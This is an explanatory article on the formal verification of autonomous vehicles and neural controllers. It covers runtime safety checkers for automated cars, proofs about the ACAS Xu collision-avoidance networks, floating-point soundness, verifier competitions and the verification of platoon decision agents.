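Pek proves by induction that the car begins every cycle with a safe manoeuvre in storage. The car starts at a standstill in a safe place, and its first stored manoeuvre is to stay there. In each later cycle, the car checks a new plan. If the plan passes, the car follows the approved part and stores the new safe manoeuvre that goes with it. If the plan fails, the car follows the old manoeuvre. In both cases it enters the next cycle with a safe manoeuvre available, so the same reasoning applies to that cycle.

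The proof depends on the old manoeuvre remaining safe after the traffic has moved. It does, because the checker compared it with every legal movement other road users could make before the manoeuvre ends, including any they have made since the check.

The safety argument does not depend on how good the planner is. If the planner proposes poor plans, the car will stop often, but safely.

### Tests on a track and on recorded traffic

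Pek and colleagues put the checker in a BMW 7 Series and ran 127 tests on a closed track near Munich on 13 and 14 August 2018, in weather from heavy rain to sunshine. Foam dummies stood in for a parked car and a pedestrian. For safety, all moving road users existed only in the car's software. In some tests, the researchers used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. Pek and Althoff give computing times for three of the tests:

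| Obstacle | Fail-safe manoeuvre | Speed at its start | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam car in the lane | Brake to a stop | about 10 m/s | 13 ms |
| Simulated car that cuts in and brakes hard | Swerve onto the shoulder | 12.5 m/s | 26 ms |
| Foam pedestrian with simulated walking | Swerve into the next lane | 12.2 m/s | 23 ms |

The car avoided a collision in every test. The hardest swerve reached a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s², well below the 8 m/s² that the settings allowed. The tests show that a real car can follow these manoeuvres, even on a wet road. They provide less evidence about how the car reacts to traffic, because the researchers chose how the simulated road users moved. In the pedestrian test, for example, they timed the step into the road so that the car had to swerve.

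Pek recorded three scenes of more complicated traffic in the Munich area and replayed them with a simulated car. In the first, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. For about three seconds the checker could not rule out a collision with an oncoming vehicle, so the car slowed towards a stop at the edge of the junction. Once a cyclist had gone by, a new plan passed the check and the car turned ahead of the oncoming traffic. The fail-safe manoeuvre had to end either before the junction or beyond it.

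The second scene was a lane change into dense traffic. The checker kept a manoeuvre for returning to the original lane, but the car never needed it. In the third scene, a pedestrian looking at a phone stepped off the pavement, and the car slowed to let him cross.

Pek repeated the first and third scenes with a planner that ignored other road users. The car still had no collisions. At the junction it braked harder, at up to 6 m/s², and in the pedestrian scene it switched back and forth between new plans and fail-safe manoeuvres. It averaged 6.36 m/s there, compared with 6.09 m/s with a sensible planner. This is good evidence that the checker can prevent a bad planner from causing collisions, although the recorded people couldn't react to the simulated car.

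### How often the checker interferes

The proof would also hold for a checker that let the car move only on an empty road. Tech Briefs quotes Althoff as saying that the safety module caused no loss of driving performance in simulations. Pek tested this on four drives through afternoon commuter traffic along a 17-kilometre route between two BMW sites. A person drove, and the software later treated the driver's steering and acceleration at each moment as a plan to keep both unchanged for the next six seconds.

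On the drive with the most interventions, 6,056 of 6,157 checks passed, or 98.36 per cent. Pek examined the other 101 by hand:

| Cause of the failed check | Number | Situation unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Sensor readings too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | No |
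| Optimisation software failed to find an existing manoeuvre | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped road to park | 7 | No |

The failure rate of 1.64 per cent amounts to almost five failed checks a minute over the 21-minute drive. The failures came in clusters, and the car would often have recovered within a moment. The longest unnecessary intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s. Passengers would probably notice that, although Pek and Althoff think they would not do so immediately. More than half of the failures were unjustified, but most of those came from missing right-of-way rules, which developers could add.

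Pek reports no dangerous situations that the checker missed, but this result follows from counting every situation that met the specification as safe. The study therefore could not reveal dangers that the specification left out.

Pek also asked 31 people to try an adaptive cruise control in a driving simulator, with and without the checker. With the checker, they felt significantly safer in four of five motorway scenarios and significantly more comfortable in three. However, only the version with the checker received information about vehicles cutting in, so the study can't separate the benefit of checking from the benefit of that information.

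The computation was fast enough on the recorded drives. Prediction took 20 milliseconds on average and planning the manoeuvre took 16, while a new check began about every 210 milliseconds. Busy scenes take longer because each road user adds work. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff deal with this by computing a rough, cautious answer first and refining it if time remains. A late answer is not dangerous, because the car still has its stored manoeuvre.

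### A fixed checker around changing software

The Munich checker is a form of Simplex, a wider pattern of runtime assurance. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, a capable learned controller runs under a monitor, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the monitor detects unsafe behaviour. NASA's floating limiter followed much the same pattern, but it reacted to commands that the network had already issued. The Munich checker acts earlier, before the car follows a plan. It also computes a new backup manoeuvre for each scene instead of relying on one standby controller for every scene.

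Any Simplex design has to switch to its backup while the backup can still succeed. If the switch happens only when the car is five metres from a wall, even perfect brakes may not stop it in time. The Munich method uses the time-to-react to calculate its switching point, whereas NASA's engineers had to tune theirs in simulation.

This design makes the car's software easier to update. Pek and colleagues argue that only the checker needs certification, because it checks every plan the planner produces. Developers could then retrain a learned planner every week without repeating the safety proof. They would still have to test whether the new version drives well, since a worse planner could make the car stop at every junction.

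Pek tested this idea on a planner trained by reinforcement learning to change lanes on a simulated motorway with about 50 other vehicles. Every 3.5 seconds the planner chose to stay in its lane or move left or right, and a filter allowed only the choices that kept the car in an invariably safe state. In ten runs of just over eight minutes each, the car had no collisions and averaged 17.3 m/s against a target of 19.5 m/s. When Pek switched the filter off, the same planner crashed in nine of the ten runs, once after only 30 seconds. The planner had been trained with the filter on and had not needed to learn to avoid collisions, so this comparison doesn't indicate how safely a planner trained without a filter would drive. But developers can't treat the filter as optional once they have trained a planner with it.

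The checker takes its list of road users from the perception software, so developers still need fresh evidence for every change to that software, including retraining the detector.

An end-to-end driver, a single learned model that turns sensor data directly into steering and speed commands, is hard to check this way. Pek points out that engineers cannot extract a list of objects or a planned trajectory from such a model, and the checker needs both. The commuter study suggests a way to supply the missing trajectory. Pek created one there by holding a human driver's commands constant, and developers could do the same with a model's commands. They would still need separate perception software to locate other road users.

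Zheng and colleagues address the same gap in their 2026 proposal for vehicles that use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. The model would help build an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and degrees of uncertainty, that a monitor could check, but it would not control the vehicle directly. If the uncertainty became too great, the software would have to report "unknown" instead of passing on its best guess. The proposal is a research agenda without road tests, and it gives up some of the simplicity that makes end-to-end driving attractive. The monitor would also still depend on a description that a learned model helped produce.

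### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The proof assumes that the car detects every road user who comes within view. It allows for errors in measured position and speed, but assumes they never exceed a set limit. In the BMW, that limit came from the standard deviation of each measurement, which describes its typical error. If the checker allows one standard deviation either way, normally distributed errors will exceed the limit about a third of the time.

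Koschi and Althoff (2020) add "phantom" road users in places the sensors can't see, such as behind a parked van, so that the car approaches as if someone might emerge. Phantoms don't help when a pedestrian is in plain view and the detector fails to recognise them, because the checker treats that part of the road as empty. Pek describes the method as "garbage in, safety out", which is fair when the sensors report their own uncertainty, but not when the detector misses someone without indicating uncertainty.

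The guarantee also depends on the assumed limits on what other road users can do. In the track tests, the checker was set to assume that other vehicles brake at no more than 5 m/s², but Pek, Koschi and Althoff used 8 m/s² in their simulations. The higher limit increases the safe distance between two cars at 10 m/s from 5.5 to 9.25 metres, so setting this limit too low can cause the same kind of collision as at the pedestrian crossing.

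The track tests assumed that pedestrians move no faster than 2 m/s, a brisk walk. Pek based this limit on an ISO standard written to protect factory workers near machinery. A child running after a ball can easily go faster, and would then leave the region the checker computed.

Some people also break the rules. The law in Pek's specification forbids pedestrians to cross in front of passing cars, so the checker would normally assume that the man with the phone would not step out. Pek removed that rule for him before the simulation began, and suggests that a separate prediction program could make such decisions. The car's success in this scene therefore depended on a person or another program suspecting that he would step out. If the checker drops a rule only after someone has broken it, the car may have no manoeuvre left that avoids them.

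Because following drivers must keep their distance, the rule lets the car brake hard in its own lane without checking whether the driver behind can stop. If that driver is too close, Pek and Althoff would hold the driver responsible, but the passengers in both cars may still be hurt. When the vehicle behind is also automated, its planner must be considered too, as in the platoon case discussed later.

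Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, is another way to define road users' duties to each other. According to Pek and Althoff, it builds on traffic rules such as the duty not to hit the vehicle in front. The car calculates safe distances ahead and to the sides, and brakes when it is about to come closer than one of them allows. Pek and Althoff object that RSS relies on other people following common-sense rules, which they may not do, and that it lacks a formal specification against which a car could verify its trajectory.

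Pek and Althoff are describing a competing method, and their first objection partly applies to their own, which relies on other people following traffic law. When someone breaks a rule, their checker allows for more of that person's possible movements, but this can happen too late. Their second objection is more useful to a regulator, who could inspect the Munich rules one by one and change a number. However, Pek says that policymakers, manufacturers and transport companies have yet to agree on what those numbers should be.

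The car also needs a safe place to stop. In one simulation, a vehicle cut in and braked while an obstacle blocked the lane to the left, leaving the hard shoulder as the only escape. Pek recommends that the law let automated cars use the hard shoulder in emergencies. During the commuter drive, a pedestrian entered the road and the checker could not find a new manoeuvre that would stop the car in its lane. The human driver steered around the pedestrian, partly in the oncoming lane, which the checker's rules did not permit.

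The braking limit also assumes a certain grip. A limit of 4 m/s² leaves a margin on wet asphalt, but on ice a car may brake at only 1 m/s². Its stopping distance from 10 m/s would be 53 metres instead of 15.5, and a stored manoeuvre based on the shorter distance would fail.

Finally, the proof covers the mathematics but not the program in the car. Pek acknowledges that a memory error could corrupt the calculation and that the brakes could fail. To meet ISO 26262's level D, the checker and everything it relies on would have to fail less than once per 100 million hours, and the prototype was far from meeting that requirement. The checker has only a few thousand lines of code, so Pek and colleagues think companies could prove it correct with existing tools. A proof about a learned detector would also have to cover the network's weights.

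## Mathematical proofs about a neural collision-avoidance system

The Munich checker treats the planner as a black box and proves only that the checker's own calculation is safe. Other researchers write proofs about the network itself, including its weights. One of their most popular test cases is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an uncrewed aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its networks are small and fixed after training, and their inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed. Engineers can therefore specify part of the networks' behaviour precisely, which they can't do for a pedestrian detector.

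### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu began as a large table that its designers computed in advance. The system uses seven values to find its advice:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
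- the previous advisory

The system can issue five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (a turn of 1.5 degrees a second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees a second).

Katz, Barrett and colleagues explain in *Reluplex* (2017) that the table needed over 2 GB of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft computers. Developers replaced it with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 MB, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of separation. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs, passes them through 300 units in six layers, and gives every advisory a score. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

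A table has a finite number of entries, but a network also produces an output for every value in between. Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for the networks because a fault could lie between the simulated points.

### Proving a property for every input in a region

Each unit in these networks multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. If the total is negative, the unit outputs zero, and otherwise it outputs the total. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a network of two such units, a and b, which has one input x and one output y:

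a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Testing can't prove this, because there are infinitely many values of x.

A verifier can begin by bounding each unit. Since x is at most 1, a is between 0 and 1. The same is true of b, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows a and b to both equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

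The verifier then splits the problem into two cases:

- If x is zero or more, then b = 0 and y = x, so y is at most 1.
- If x is zero or less, then a = 0 and y = −x, so y is again at most 1.

The two cases cover the whole range, so the property holds for every input in it. Splitting works because each unit stays either on or off within a case, which reduces the network to linear formulas.

With 300 units, there could be 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. Their verifier, Reluplex, searches for an input that breaks the property and delays splitting into cases for as long as it can. It stores two values for each unit, one before negative values are set to zero and one after. During the search, the second value may temporarily differ from what the first implies.

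For example, we could use Reluplex to check whether y can be between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. It starts with every value at zero and raises y to 0.5. This requires a to output 0.5, but the total going into a is still zero. Reluplex raises that total to 0.5, which forces x to 0.5. The total going into b becomes −0.5, so b correctly outputs zero. All the values are now consistent, so Reluplex has found an answer, x = 0.5, without splitting.

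Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds, which can show that a unit must be on or off throughout a case. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input can break the property.

### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and some on only one. The times below are totals for the checks that finished.

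| Situation | Required output | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out | 110 |
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 | 7.8 |
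| Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 | 3.5 |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved for 1 | 5.4 |
| Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 50 |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation, last advisory weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | False for 1 | 11 |
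| Intruder nearby, last advisory weak right | Strong left | Proved for 1 | 28 |
| Intruder far away, in a different network | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 5.5 |

The developers accepted the 35 failures in the second row because the property they had written was too strict for networks that are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The failure after a weak left turn was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. It had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

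The running time depends heavily on the size of the region. In a separate test, Katz and colleagues asked whether small changes to the inputs could change the advisory. For one starting point, ruling this out took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 in each input and 4 hours for changes of up to 0.1.

Each proof also covers only the region written into the property. The property for an approaching intruder covers distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, with the aircraft flying at 980 feet a second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. They are nearly head-on, so they meet in less than a second, and a strong turn would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. The proof confirms that the networks would order a turn, but if both aircraft are at the same altitude, the turn comes much too late to keep them apart.

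### Collisions over a whole encounter

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the system avoids collisions throughout an encounter. Engineers call this closed-loop verification because each advisory moves the aircraft, which changes the system's next inputs. Bak and Tran assumed, in the system's favour, that its sensors were perfect, that the aircraft obeyed every advisory immediately, and that the intruder flew straight at a constant speed.

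Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, and divided all such situations into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to see whether they would have given the advisory that led to the collision. If so, the search went back another second. Each group's search ended when no earlier situation remained, or when it reached one where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range.

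The researchers rounded positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks, so that the number of situations would be finite. A collision in the rounded system might not happen in the real one, so they replayed each candidate collision without rounding.

The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get away. In a second, more worrying encounter, the intruder was approaching from behind, and the aircraft was already moving clear of its path when the system turned it back into danger. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. This is a large jump in the input but no change in the real direction.

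The ten properties could not rule out these encounters, because each concerns a single run of a single network. An encounter can last more than two minutes, and the system may switch networks whenever the advisory changes. None of the properties requires the aircraft to stay out of the intruder's path from one decision to the next. Proofs about single decisions would prove collision avoidance only if someone also proved that the permitted decisions always lead to safe positions.

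Random simulation was a poor substitute for the backward search. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 unsafe encounters. When they were closing vertically, there were only about seven in all 150 million.

Bak and Tran did prove the system safe for a narrower range of conditions, in which the aircraft carrying it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second. The proof took 32 minutes, but it applies only if the aircraft rounds its inputs as the analysis did, which makes the network behave like a large table again. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two fast aircraft can close by more than 2,000 feet between checks, so they could pass through the danger zone undetected. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to cover this. They again found a collision in the original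 system at 950 to 1,000 feet a second.

These results are about an early prototype. They don't establish that replacing the table caused the collisions, because Bak and Tran analysed only the networks.

### Rounding errors in the computer

Most proofs about networks treat weights and scores as exact real numbers, but a computer rounds them to a fixed number of digits, so the order of the arithmetic can affect the answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example in standard double precision, rounding down. Evaluated from left to right, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 equals 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 equals 1.

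Each unit of a network adds up many products, and parallel processors may add them in a different order each time. The same weights can therefore give slightly different scores on two computers, or in two runs on one computer. Szász and colleagues proved that a property a verifier correctly establishes for a network in real-number arithmetic can fail when the network runs on a computer. They also built networks with hidden features that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change the output. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

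Those networks were sabotaged, but in an ordinary network, rounding should matter mainly when two advisories have almost the same score. Developers could address this by specifying the processor and the order of operations, then proving that the right advisory wins by more than the largest possible rounding error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is part of newer work that accounts for rounding when certifying networks.

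Reluplex, the verifier, also makes rounding errors. It checked its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded a millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee that they are correct.

### How far verifiers reach in 2026

Checks that took Reluplex hours now take seconds. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. The tools proved that the property held in 139 checks and found violations in the other 47. PyRAT, one of the three, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 42 checks. The speedup comes partly from graphics processors, which the leading tools use to examine many cases at once.

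Results for other networks were mixed:

| Network | Property | Most checks solved by one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Controller that steers a taxiing aircraft | Output stays close to a simpler formula | 60 of 60 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 18 of 18 |
| Small object detector | At least one box still identifies the object | 66 of 72 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 36 of 45, all violations |
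| Image classifiers trained to resist small changes | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 38 of 60 |

The size of a network is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The size of the input region that a proof must cover also matters, and for images these regions are usually tiny. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the tools had to prove that a classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof doesn't cover other changes to the image, such as a pedestrian wearing a different coat.

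Verifiers can also be wrong. The judges marked one answer from the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, as incorrect, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. On a benchmark of 200 image checks, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The judges accept a reported proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, and none did, so ACT received full marks. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but a regulator would need stronger evidence than the lack of a counterexample.

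The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect answers. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### A proved rule for highway driving

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, connect single decisions to safety over a whole journey. They studied a car that follows another in one lane and uses a neural network to choose whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. KeYmaera X is a program for proving statements about systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

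The proof starts with a rule that allows only actions that leave the car able to stop behind the one ahead. As in the Munich checker, this must hold even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can and the network's car reacts late and brakes with only its guaranteed minimum force. Prebet and colleagues proved that if the car starts in a state that meets this condition and takes only allowed actions, it will always meet the condition and so never hit the car ahead, however long the trip.

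The remaining step was to check whether the network chooses an allowed action in every such state. A verifier called NCubeV found that it does not, listing 14,917 regions of violations in 3.6 hours. The researchers simulated examples from these regions and got 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have avoided, and 3,593 crashes when the car ahead made an emergency stop.

The researchers then trained a smaller network in traffic where the car ahead often braked suddenly. It had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs with emergency braking. But in 1.9 hours NCubeV found 11,059 regions where the network violated the rule, and examples from those regions produced 8,713 crashes with emergency braking. KeYmaera X had proved the rule safe, but both networks violated it. The rule was still useful as a runtime monitor. When software blocked the actions it forbade, the first network's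 crash rate behind a braking car fell from 99.6 per cent to zero in 1,000 runs.

Much of the trouble came from differences between the mathematical model and the simulator. The specification defined "brake" as slowing down. In the simulator's default settings, the command lowered a target speed by one step. If a car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" would lower the target to 15 m/s and the car would still speed up. Prebet and colleagues had to change this setting and train a new network before their proof could apply.

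The simulated drivers also rarely braked hard, so the first network had little chance to learn from emergencies. Some crashes happened even though the car braked as the proof required. The simulator calculated movement in short steps, and these crashes disappeared when the researchers made the steps shorter. The error here was in the simulator, but the model used in a proof can also be wrong, and the proof cannot show which of the two matches a real road.

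### After retraining

A proof about a network depends on the network's weights. In the two-unit example, b multiplies x by −1. If retraining changes this weight to −1.2, the old proof no longer applies, although the property is still true because y reaches at most 1.2. If the weight becomes −1.6, the property is false, because y is 1.6 when x is −1. The developer needs a new check to tell whether the property still holds.

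The ACAS Xu network with the weak-left fault had passed both checks for an intruder directly ahead. Retraining it to correct the fault would invalidate the proofs from those two checks. Proofs about the other 44 networks would still hold, because their weights would not change. A closed-loop proof would no longer hold for any part of the system, because a single encounter can involve several networks.

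Incremental verification tries to reuse part of the old proof. Finding a good set of splits can take much of a verifier's time, so the verifier can save the splits and test each case again with the new weights. In the small example, splitting at x = 0 still works when the weight is −1.2, and two short calculations complete the new proof. If a case no longer holds, the verifier splits it further or finds a real violation. This method saves the most time when retraining changes the weights only slightly. A network retrained from scratch may behave almost identically but have very different weights, so the old splits may be of little use.

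Developers can also prove a property in advance for a range of weights. In the example, y stays at or below 1.5 for any weight on b's input between −1.5 and 0, so an update within that range needs no new proof. According to Ladner and colleagues, the latest version of the NNV verifier can handle changes to weights. When thousands of weights change at once, though, the bounds are likely to become loose, and the range over which a verifier can prove the property may be too small for a useful update.

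A developer may also want to know where the new network differs from the old one. The competition's new property format, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows one property to refer to several networks. A verifier could use it to search for inputs on which the two versions give different advisories, since any such difference might be a regression. But comparing two networks doubles the number of units to analyze. A similar property compares two copies of one network over all inputs, and Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks.

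It also helps to keep the network's weights out of as much of the proof as possible. The highway rule of Prebet and colleagues does not refer to the network, so their proof of the rule still holds after retraining, and only the network has to be checked again. That check takes a few hours at most for networks this small, so repeating all of it may be simpler than working out which parts of the old result are still valid.

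## A platoon of vehicles that decide for themselves

The highway rule of Prebet and colleagues protects a car from whatever the car ahead does, without requiring the two cars to agree on anything. Vehicles in a platoon, a line driving close together on a motorway, do have to agree on what they do. One vehicle requests a place in the line, another opens a gap, and a decision that suits one can endanger the rest. Engineers call such a group a multi-agent system because each vehicle acts on its own information and the outcome depends on how the vehicles interact.

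In *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that vehicles can join and leave a platoon safely. A professional driver controls the lead vehicle. The followers control their own speed and steering, but each has a human on board who changes lanes by hand. The proof covers the program that makes a follower's high-level decisions, such as when to switch the steering to automatic. The researchers left the controllers that hold speed and distance to conventional engineering analysis.

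### Beliefs, goals and plans

Each vehicle's decision program is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. A belief is an entry in the program's memory about the world, such as "the leader has agreed". A desire, or goal, is a state the program acts to bring about, and an intention is a task it is carrying out. All three are stored as data, so engineers can check the reasons for an action as well as the action itself.

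Programmers also write a library of plans, each with a trigger, a set of conditions and a list of actions. The agent reads its sensors and messages, updates its beliefs, picks a plan whose conditions hold and carries out one step before looking again. These are the main plans for joining:

| What the agent believes | What it does |
|---|---|
| It has no permission to join | Leaves speed and steering to the driver, asks the leader, waits |
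| It has permission but is in the wrong lane | Calls for the lane change, waits |
| It is in the right lane but too far back | Switches speed control to automatic, waits |
| It is close enough to the vehicle ahead | Switches steering to automatic |
| Both controllers are on | Reports to the leader, waits for confirmation |

Suppose a lorry is to join in front of vehicle X. Its agent sends a request to the leader, which tells X to fall back. Once X has opened a gap of about 17 metres, the leader gives permission. The lorry's driver changes lane, the agent turns on automatic speed control, and the lorry closes up on the vehicle ahead. When it is less than 20 metres away, the agent turns on automatic steering and reports to the leader. The leader then tells X to shorten its gap to about 5 metres and confirms that the lorry has joined. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) gave these distances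 in an earlier version of the paper with the same title.

The agent keeps choosing plans until it believes it has joined. If the leader withdraws permission halfway through, the first plan applies again, so the agent returns speed and steering to the driver and sends a new request.

The leader handles only one request at a time. Otherwise, one vehicle might open a gap to leave while the vehicle behind it opened another for a newcomer. The platoon could then stretch too far, or close up on the newcomer.

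### Why the proof has two halves

A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated property. Kamali and colleagues used two, AJPF and Uppaal. AJPF runs the agent's actual code, so its results apply to the program that controls the vehicle, but it is slow and cannot check timing properties. Uppaal can check them, but it works on timed automata instead of the agent's code. Timed automata are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached.

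AJPF could not check the whole platoon because of state explosion. A very simple vehicle might have five states: outside the platoon, waiting for permission, changing lane, closing up and joined. Two such vehicles have 5 × 5 = 25 joint states, three have 125, and ten have almost ten million. The real agent had 1,396 states, so three such agents could have up to 2.7 billion joint states, not counting the leader, the clocks and any messages in transit. Many of those combinations can never occur, but the checker has to determine which ones.

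The researchers therefore used AJPF to check one agent at a time, with simple models standing in for its vehicle and the other agents. For Uppaal, they reduced the agent to the messages and commands it exchanges with its surroundings. An algorithm deleted states in which the agent exchanged nothing and merged states that looked the same from outside. This cut the number of states from 1,396 to 34. Three agents of that size have at most 39,304 joint states.

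### What the checks proved

With AJPF, the researchers proved properties of the agent's decisions, including these:

- If the agent never believes that the leader has agreed, it never starts the lane change.
- If it never believes that it has changed lane, it never turns on automatic speed control.
- If it never believes that it is close enough to the vehicle ahead, it never turns on automatic steering.
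- If it asks to join, receives permission and is not yet in the right lane, it eventually starts the lane change.

The first three are safety properties, which rule out bad actions, and an agent that never did anything would satisfy them. The last is a liveness property, which requires progress. None of the four guarantees that the agent's beliefs are true, so a faulty distance sensor could still lead it to turn on the steering too early.

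The researchers used Uppaal to check a platoon of a leader and three other vehicles. They proved that a vehicle receives permission to join only after another has made room for it, and that the gap closes again afterwards. They also proved that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds and leaving takes 30 to 50. The joining times are 20 seconds longer than the total of the paper's figures for opening the gap, changing lane, closing up and restoring the gap, which is 30 to 70 seconds. Message delays may account for the difference, but Kamali and colleagues do not list them separately.

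The Uppaal checks took less than three seconds, partly because the leader handles one request at a time, which leaves few possible orders of events to explore. Checking a single agent took about 20 minutes according to the 2017 version of the paper and about 12 hours according to the 2016 version. The 2017 conclusion still cites the 12-hour figure for some properties.

Kamali and colleagues note that the Uppaal model can represent a platoon of any length if engineers add more copies of the vehicle. But each length needs its own check, because a proof for three followers does not establish the same property for ten.

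### Testing the argument that joins the halves

A theorem connects the two sets of results. Suppose each agent meets its belief properties when its surroundings may respond at any time, and the whole platoon meets its timing properties when simplified agents replace the real ones. Then the platoon with the real agents meets both sets of properties.

The first half considers more cases than can really happen. Even if a vehicle always answers a command within three seconds, the untimed model includes answers that take three hours. If the agent never changes lane without permission in any of these cases, it will not change lane without permission when the answer arrives on time. The second half requires the simplified agent to exchange the same messages as the real one. The theorem also assumes that the agent computes instantly, which is reasonable when lane changes take 20 seconds.

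This reasoning is sound if its premises hold, but one of them proved false during the study. In the first model of the agent's surroundings, every lane change the agent requested succeeded. The agent had no plan for a failed lane change, and AJPF could not detect this because the model never included such a failure. The researchers found the problem while using a driving simulator, then corrected the model and the agent.

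Another premise depends on a manual step: the researchers built the Uppaal version themselves after the algorithm had reduced the agent to 34 states. A mistake in that version could leave out a sequence of messages that the real agent can produce, and neither model checker would detect the omission.

The theorem also requires each property to concern either beliefs or time, and some hazards involve both. Suppose the lorry's driver hesitates for more than a minute after receiving permission. By the study's figures, the leader waits at most 55 seconds for the lorry's report, then tells X to close the gap. If the lorry's agent still believes it has permission, the driver may move into a shrinking gap. To rule this out, engineers would have to prove that the agent drops the belief within, say, two seconds of the leader giving up, which neither half of the proof can show. The distance controllers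 might still prevent a collision, but the proof does not cover them.

The verification also does not cover radio failures. Kamali and colleagues assume that a platoon with unreliable communication dissolves, but the verified agent has no procedure for dissolving the platoon or handling delayed messages. When they considered adding both, the agent became too large for AJPF to verify any property.

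Splitting the proof makes later changes easier to verify. The original study assumed that lane changes were safe. In *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018) added a controller that checks for space. A vehicle first "claims" part of the next lane, much as a driver signals, and turns the claim into a "reservation" if no other vehicle's claim or reservation overlaps it. The reservation includes the vehicle's braking distance. The agent's code hardly changed, so the researchers could reuse the proofs about its decisions. The space controller already had a proof, so only the timing needed a new check.

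### When the agent is a neural network

A neural agent has no plan library to inspect. Its network takes in the state of its surroundings and produces an action. Engineers can still use the methods for single networks described in the previous section to prove that the agent never orders a lane change when the "permission" input is zero. But they cannot trace the action to a belief.

*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) studies a neural agent that makes a series of decisions in an environment where the same action can have several outcomes. It proves that no algorithm can always determine whether such an agent will eventually reach a given state. The proof encodes a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, in the agent's environment, using two real numbers to store the machine's memory. An algorithm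 that could always predict whether the agent reaches that state could also predict whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

This result depends on numbers with unlimited digits, so rounding the inputs, as Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu, avoids the problem. The theorem rules out a general method for exact numbers, but it doesn't prevent engineers from verifying a particular system.

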